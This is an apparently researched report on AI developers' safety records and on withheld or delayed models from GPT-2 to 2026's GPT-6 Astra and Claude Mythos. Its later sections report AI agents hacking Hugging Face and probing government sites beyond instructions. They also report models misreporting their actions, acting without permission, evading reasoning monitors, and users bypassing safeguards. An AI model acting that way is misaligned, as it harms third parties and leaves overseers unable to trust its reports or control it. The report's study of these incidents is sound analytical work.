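Expert reviewers graded the conduct of nine developers in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI (0.65), the Chinese company DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) all failed, and no company earned an A in any area.

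The grades can change quickly. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The index has two weaknesses as a measure of experts' trust in developers. The Future of Life Institute, which designed it, is a campaign group. The reviewers relied on public data and information from the companies, so a company may score higher by disclosing more. The reviewers could check whether a developer had a plan for a dangerous model more easily than whether it would follow the plan once a competitor had moved ahead.

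### Letters from company staff

Distrust among insiders is older than most of today's public debate. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the founders did so mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts played a part.

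In 2024, several former OpenAI employees signed an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They accused advanced AI companies of stifling criticism and oversight and of retaliating against people who raise safety concerns, as The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Releasing a risky model is usually legal, so an employee who warns the public about it may have no protection.

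"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, had far more signatories and was more comfortable to sign. On its first day 1,134 people signed, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August the number had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

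The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. It warns particularly about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they don't want a pause but want the option of one later (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

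OpenAI endorsed this letter as a company, in a statement quoted by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and executives at several companies later called for a slowdown themselves, so the letter shouldn't be read as a revolt against management. Its text is consistent with an employee signing because they doubt that their own employer would stop when it should, but also with one signing because they trust their employer and doubt its rivals.

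Either way, the signatories were asking for something that one company's voluntary restraint doesn't provide. Experts told Nolan that a developer can't credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. Ruth, the hypothetical chemistry teacher, had a similar worry.

In another letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of their AI. They signed after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic rejected. The letter concerns how customers use a model rather than whether to release it, but the signatories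 evidently thought their employers might yield to the pressure.

### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the organisers' examples included Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

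By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the organisers' count in *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Few signatories are AI company insiders. The statement's website lists about 90 people with their positions, including a former OpenAI researcher and a co-founder of xAI, but none names Anthropic as a current or past employer.

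The coalition was broad partly because people could sign the statement for different reasons. Constantin notes that it includes both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The statement criticises Anthropic for lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and people who want strict laws can support that charge as easily as people who want none. The organisers complained more specifically that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A signature therefore shows that a person distrusts Anthropic, but not that they want it to hold back more models. Some signatories run other technology companies, including an AI start-up.

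Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, signed too, four months after their institute's index ranked Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic's C+ can be the highest grade in the index and still be too low for a company that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own share prospectus.

Anthropic responded with a general defence. In an article published ten days after the statement, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, and that it remains true to its vision. The reply restates the company's purpose but doesn't explain why dropping a commitment to pause was consistent with it.

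Some former insiders are as critical as the signatories. The researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*). On the day of the share sale, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees.

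### Why signatures are not a staff survey

The number of signatures on a letter depends on how many people share its concern and how many of those are willing to say so. If 60% of a company's 5,000 employees are worried and 10% of those sign, the letter gets 300 signatures. It also gets 300 if only 10% are worried but 60% of those sign. An outsider who sees only the signatures can't tell these two cases apart.

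Even the July letter represents a minority of staff. Its 1,324 signatories came from several companies, and they would have made up about a quarter of Anthropic's workforce as of November if they had all worked there. Employees who didn't sign may disagree with the letter, may agree but dislike open letters, or may never have read it.

The risk of signing also differed between the letters. In 2024 the signatories accused companies of retaliation, so some people who agreed with them probably kept quiet. In July 2026 an Anthropic employee could sign the same document as the chief executive, which carried little risk and may even have looked good. The increase from a handful of names to more than a thousand is therefore poor evidence that concern among staff has grown nearly as much. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees would be far more informative than either letter.

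Resignations create a different selection effect, because people who lose faith in a developer are more likely to leave. As a result, former employees look more critical than average, and the colleagues who stay are more trusting. Former employees can usually speak more freely, but their knowledge of the company goes out of date.

### Closeness and private evidence

Whether people closer to AI trust developers more seems to depend on the kind of closeness. Japanese consumers who use AI tend to trust it more, as do heavy users in Anthropic's American survey, and people who work on AI tend to be more optimistic about its effects. This may be because people who already liked AI are more likely to use it or work on it. People who have seen how developers make decisions disagree, from the founders who still defend Anthropic to the researcher who protested outside its offices, and many of them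 want outside help with the decision to slow down.

A bad experience can also change an insider's mind. Sam Altman of OpenAI had been a leading advocate of faster development. After his company's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, he called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

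Staff have evidence that the public lacks. One of the two OpenAI models in that break-in was an internal research prototype the company never meant to release. Employees who worked on it knew what it could do, while outsiders learned about it only because it had attacked another company. But even insiders can miss a lot. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

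Outside experts are in a weaker position because they usually can't see the tests that a company keeps private, though a machine-learning professor can judge a published safety test better than most people. The evidence relevant to the charges in the November statement is largely public, including Anthropic's safety policy and what it told investors. A signatory with a Fields Medal has no special insight into those documents. Employees could add what outsiders can't see, such as which test results alarmed them and what their managers did next.

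## Which models have developers held back, and how long did the restraint last?

Since 2019, developers have withheld, delayed or limited about a dozen well-known models because of their risks, not counting Claude Mythos Preview. Before 2023, the public waited seven months to two years for the model or a successor, while the waits that began and ended in 2025 and 2026 lasted weeks. Rivals often released something similar in the meantime, and at least twice the harm a developer feared came from someone else's product.

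### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. Its staff feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November, nine months after the announcement.

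OpenAI used the time for research with partners, including Cornell University, which studied how easily generated text fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute, which studied how extremists might use the model. In May, OpenAI published samples from all four versions so that others could build detectors before the larger versions came out. In August, it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the largest one.

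OpenAI staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody doing it. Most of these people showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues attribute their interest to press coverage of the model's announcement. In November 2019, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The monitoring was mainly informative about amateurs, because an intelligence agency doesn't discuss its plans on public forums.

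Misuse may have been low because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because the 774-million-parameter version had been public for three months by then without visible harm.

OpenAI couldn't have kept the technology to itself for much longer anyway. A student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish after talking to researchers, while the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

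Other organisations also became more careful. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their text generator, Grover, in stages, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its internal language models private. But a staged release works only while the developer controls the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

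### Google's models and the first Claude

Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021. The company warned that such models can reproduce biases, hateful speech and misleading information. It kept LaMDA internal except for a small public trial that began in August 2022. In May 2022, its researchers described Imagen, which turns text into pictures. They declined to release the code or a public demonstration because of possible misuse and the social biases in images collected from the web.

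When Google held back Imagen, OpenAI was already letting selected users try its image generator DALL-E 2, and Stable Diffusion became freely available in August 2022. People soon used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, one of the abuses critics of image generators had feared. Google offered Imagen to business customers in 2023.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 put much more pressure on Google. The company opened Bard, a chatbot that first ran on a version of LaMDA, to the public in March 2023, 22 months after announcing LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard had already contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, so at least the fear of misleading answers was justified. But Google's motives were mixed. Jeff Dean, who then led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had more "reputational risk" than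 a start-up, CNBC reported. Concern for its reputation can protect the public too, but it becomes a reason to release once the company looks slow.

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing it. The FAQ page *What is Anthropic’s Claude and what is it capable of?* dates the decision to that spring and the release to March 2023. Anthropic probably waited about seven months.

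Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that releasing Claude might have started "an arms race" and left too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He added that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models." ChatGPT came out about three months after Claude was ready, and the race began without Anthropic. If the aim was to prevent a race, holding Claude back delayed it by at most a few months, because preventing it required every capable rival to hold back too.

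### Voice cloning

With software that copies a voice from a short recording, a fraudster can phone a victim in the voice of a relative. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which needed three seconds of speech, but did not release it. Meta announced Voicebox that June and kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse.

OpenAI had developed its own system, Voice Engine, in late 2022. In March 2024 it revealed that a small group of partners was testing the system, under rules that required the consent of anyone whose voice they copied. A year later OpenAI still hadn't released it generally. It did sell preset voices made with the same technology, so it gave up relatively little revenue by not letting customers copy anyone they liked.

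These decisions by the large companies probably did little to prevent voice fraud, because criminals could use other tools. The start-up ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023, and users soon faked celebrities' voices with it. A year later, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

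### OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025

OpenAI originally planned to publish an open-weight model in June 2025. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the second delay in four weeks, saying the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI would not be able to recall the model after release, so it needed to find any serious faults beforehand.

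The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced a rival model, Kimi K2, in the same week. OpenAI might have wanted extra time to compete with it, though competition alone could also have led OpenAI to hurry.

The delay that Altman called indefinite ended on 5 August, after less than four weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI's researchers retrained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. This is a reasonable test for an open model because it imitates what a capable misuser could do with the weights, but it doesn't cover better retraining methods that someone might invent later.

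### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then decided task by task which could safely resume. OpenAI also suspended training for two weeks during this period, but disclosed this only on 18 August, after the suspension had ended.

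The suspension had little effect on the next product. According to Liu, Altman wrote that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing it was on hold.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. The company defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which Astra attacked a hardened web browser. The model combined several unknown flaws to escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a page.

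OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

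These are large improvements, but at a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model did not refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI added separate filters and monitoring. OpenAI chose the tests and decided that the results were good enough.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations received the model first and that paying customers were due to follow within days. Most customers waited weeks for the model, and its strongest hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

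Three weeks later, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. At the Department of Education, the agents found keys that give software access to government data. In an incident involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI gave no date for resuming training, but said it would first need to be confident that it had additional safeguards.

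On 28 September, OpenAI decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had abandoned the release and would concentrate on making future models safer, though Beaumont called the decision a delay. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission. Zeff described such a cancellation as rare for a major developer.

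OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its safety documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

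OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 before release because of its dishonesty, but the replacement, GPT-6.2, had a similar fault to some degree, since it left out obstacles. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 is than GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently considered the remaining problem acceptable.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

In August Anthropic said its existing precautions made a slowdown unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by 30 November it had announced its six-week delay. Amodei left open the possibility of extending it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

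Johnson reported that Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train other models. It is too early to know how long the pause will last. OpenAI has kept selling GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic's customers have a close alternative.

### How the cases compare

The table leaves out GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited at the government's request, and Google's brief restriction of Gemini 4 Argon, which lasted 13 days.

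| Model | Stated danger | Wait for general release | Similar model elsewhere | What ended the wait | Did the feared harm appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Fake news, impersonation, abuse | 9 months in 2019 | Yes, students replicated it | OpenAI saw little misuse | Little sign by November 2019 |
| LaMDA | Biased, hateful or misleading answers | 22 months, 2021–2023 | ChatGPT | Competition from ChatGPT | Yes, including Bard's own errors |
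| Imagen | Misuse and social bias | About a year, for businesses | DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion | Google began selling access | Yes, through other models |
| First Claude | A race between developers | About 7 months, 2022–2023 | ChatGPT | Release after ChatGPT | Yes, a rival began the race |
| VALL-E, Voicebox, Voice Engine | Fraud and impersonation | No general release by March 2025 | ElevenLabs | Had not ended by March 2025 | Yes, through other tools |
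| OpenAI's open-weight model | Misuse of weights nobody can recall | About 5 weeks beyond June 2025 | Kimi K2 | Further safety tests | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Several weeks in 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, with restricted access | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, unauthorised actions | Never released | GPT-6 Astra | A successor after 7 weeks | Impossible to observe |
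| Anthropic's new models | Misuse, unauthorised actions | At least 6 weeks from 30 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Still in force | Too early |

Shorter waits don't necessarily mean that developers have become less careful. In 2019 OpenAI had few ways to make GPT-2 safer and could mostly only watch how people used it. By 2026 it could use the wait to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to build monitoring before releasing it. But the models are far more dangerous now, and a few weeks is not long to learn how a system that can break into a hardened browser behaves.

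In most of the cases before 2025, the harm appeared even though the developer held back, so one company's restraint protected people mainly from that company's product. Restraint may still have limited the harm, since another supplier might have caused more if it had been able to copy Google's or Microsoft's model.

### Safeguards instead of a delay

Developers have sometimes shown a weaker form of restraint by releasing a model with extra safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore applied stricter safeguards, with filters that block dangerous questions on these subjects and better protection against theft of the weights. In July, OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had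 no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as highly capable as a precaution.

Customers received both products on launch day, so neither company visibly gave up sales. But the safeguard filters use computing power and sometimes refuse a legitimate question from a biologist, who may then go to a competitor. Both developers acted before they had proof of danger, which is the right approach when the risk is a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

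Because users can sometimes get past the filters, it would be misleading to count Claude Opus 4 and the first Claude as equivalent cases.

### Withdrawing a model after release

Developers have also withdrawn systems after they went wrong. An early example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Trolls taught it to write offensive messages, and Microsoft removed it and apologised.

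On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite some testers' misgivings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, which could harm someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after millions of people had used it. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could easily restore the previous version.

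In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic called the impact of these actions minimal.

Withdrawing a model after release is weaker evidence of caution than delaying its release. By the time of a withdrawal, the developer faces complaints and perhaps legal claims, so even a company that cared only about money would often withdraw the model. Withdrawal also helps only if someone notices the problem, and an overly flattering chatbot is much easier to notice than one that gives a few people useful advice about pathogens.

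### Is announced restraint a form of marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, and people raised this objection to GPT-2 in 2019. Oren Etzioni was then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had staged the release of its own model, Grover. He applauded GPT-2's gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

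Publicity can add to the danger. Monitoring of forums showed that coverage of GPT-2 drew the attention of people who wanted to misuse it. A developer worried about misuse therefore has some reason to hold back a model quietly.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a different reason for announcing the decision. He expected the field to need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and if none existed, somebody had to create them. This is a good defence of the announcement, since people can't learn from a precedent they haven't heard of, but it doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI exaggerated the danger.

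Developers have said that restraint costs them money. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei called the decision to hold back the first Claude "very commercially expensive". OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays".

But even a developer that doesn't care about safety will announce a delay if it gains more from the publicity than it loses by waiting. Outsiders therefore learn something about a developer's motives only when the loss is clearly greater than the gain.

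By this standard, the decision to hold back the first Claude is fairly strong evidence. *C* was large because ChatGPT became the best-known product, and *B* was small because Anthropic did little to publicize its decision at the time. Amodei's account, given more than three years later, certainly helps the company's image, but he couldn't have counted on that in 2022.

The August 2026 pause is weaker evidence. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue from April to June, which was $6.7 billion according to Liu. The delay to research probably cost more, but outsiders can't estimate it. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and investors were disappointed with its growth. They might have welcomed a safety reason for slow progress, or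 the pause might have alarmed them.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing, because OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away at most and admitted that its newest model was less honest than the one before. However, the company also described GPT-6.1 as its most capable model at completing long tasks and promised even more capable ones.

OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 for nine months, and any protection the delay gave people was the same whether or not OpenAI did it for publicity. The motive does help predict the next decision, because a company that holds back models for attention will stop when the attention is no longer worth the lost sales.

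### What the record misses and miscounts

The list of cases is probably incomplete, because developers don't have to reveal that they held something back. Announcing it shows rivals what is possible and may prompt unwelcome questions. OpenAI did not disclose its two-week training pause until it was over. The public learned from an essay by Amodei about legislation that Anthropic had limited its employees' use of a frontier model. If a team abandons a model halfway through training because of an alarming test, the model may never be named or disclosed.

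The opposite error is to count a delay as caution when the developer had another reason for it. A developer may delay a model because it is too expensive to run or because a competitor's is better, and safety is a more respectable reason to give. Often even people inside the company can't separate the reasons. In tests, for example, GPT-6.1 acted without permission and misreported what it had done. An assistant that does this is unsafe, but it is also a bad product that business customers would complain about.

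A developer's claim that it held back a model for safety is more credible if it committed to a threshold before testing the model. OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards for models with Critical hacking ability when Astra's results came in. Google is not known to have had a comparable rule when it decided to keep LaMDA internal. Even with a threshold, the developer decides whether a model has reached it.

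Unreported cases make restraint look rarer than it is, while mislabelled delays make the reported cases look more cautious than they were. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

An average duration based only on restraints that have ended leaves out the voice systems, which are still being held back and had already been held back for longer than most of the others. Very short delays are also easy to miss, since a company that postpones a launch by three days for an extra test has little reason to mention it.

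Outsiders with access to the company could correct some of this. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access" to its models. If such evaluators could also see planned launch dates, test results and the reasons managers gave at the time, they could tell a model that was ready and dangerous from one that was merely late. They could also report on models the company never announced, if their agreements with it allowed them to publish their findings.

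## What happened when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave it only to selected organisations. Defenders used the head start, but they found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Within about three weeks of the announcement, a rival model with similar hacking skills was on general sale. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public, and three days later the US government forced that version offline.

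### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. It was far better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

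An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, describes a test of its ability to write exploits. Testers gave the model 50 types of crash in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into an attack that could copy a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded with four bugs, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could use only one, and not reliably. The testers had left out some of the browser's protections, so this test alone doesn't show that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

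The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model independently. According to its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the Institute couldn't say whether it would successfully attack a well-defended system.

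According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic had also concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. To its credit, the company did more than it had promised by holding the model back. But the framework had no rule for the danger that worried Anthropic most, so the company could also end the restriction at any time.

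### Who got the model, and what had to change

Anthropic called its restricted-access programme Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block any automatically, because a defender looking for flaws makes much the same requests as an attacker. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

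Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It said it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. The company did not say how well the safeguards would have to perform or who else would judge them.

In mid-April the Trump administration was seeking wider access to the model for itself (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access*, 2026). At the end of the month it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, over security and computing capacity (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). On 2 June, after several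 weeks of talks with the government and others, the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

### From "yet to develop" to "robust enough" in a week

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

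Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received on the same day, but adds a set of filters. When the filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

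Anthropic had spent more than a week on these filters. It had doubled the number of people working on them during the month before the launch, and testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them. The contradiction may also come partly from how Anthropic defined adequate safeguards. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and a week later it settled for ones that it knew would block many harmless requests. But in May it had said that the safeguards weren't strong enough, and imprecision can't explain that. Anthropic hadn't published a passing score in advance, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

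In over 1,000 hours of testing, outside participants in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. However, the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway, arguing that no developer can completely rule out universal jailbreaks, but that it could make them slow and costly to use.

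### The order of 12 June

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. On 11 June, two days after the release, it told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

The two accounts of the Friday differ on how much Anthropic knew, but in both the government asked for a withdrawal and didn't get one. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and demanded that the company take both models down within 90 minutes. The models were still available when the government's order arrived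 at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. Anthropic's two posts about the affair that month leave out the earlier request.

The Commerce Department issued the order under export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to other countries. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available.

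Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and found that the bypass revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such narrow gaps, so recalling models because of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

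That argument depends on the government applying the same standard to every model. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more serious than the same gap in another company's model because the underlying model is more dangerous.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness". The source said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access rather than dismissing it.

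Whether Anthropic should have withdrawn the model depends largely on which account of the Friday is right. Anthropic asks people to trust its caution, so if officials spent hours explaining their concern, it could have paused the model for a few days while it checked. If officials gave it 90 minutes' notice and no reason, it is much harder to blame the company for refusing to recall a popular product.

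### How the models came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had repeated Amazon's test on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained one working exploit from Fable 5, and every model Anthropic tried could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are correct, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test on the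 same models.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work. According to the company, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. So the department's own testers apparently thought well of the safeguards that had prompted its order.

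The order therefore seems to have done little for security directly, but it changed Anthropic's relationship with the government. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and quick reports of serious bypasses. It also repeated its request for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

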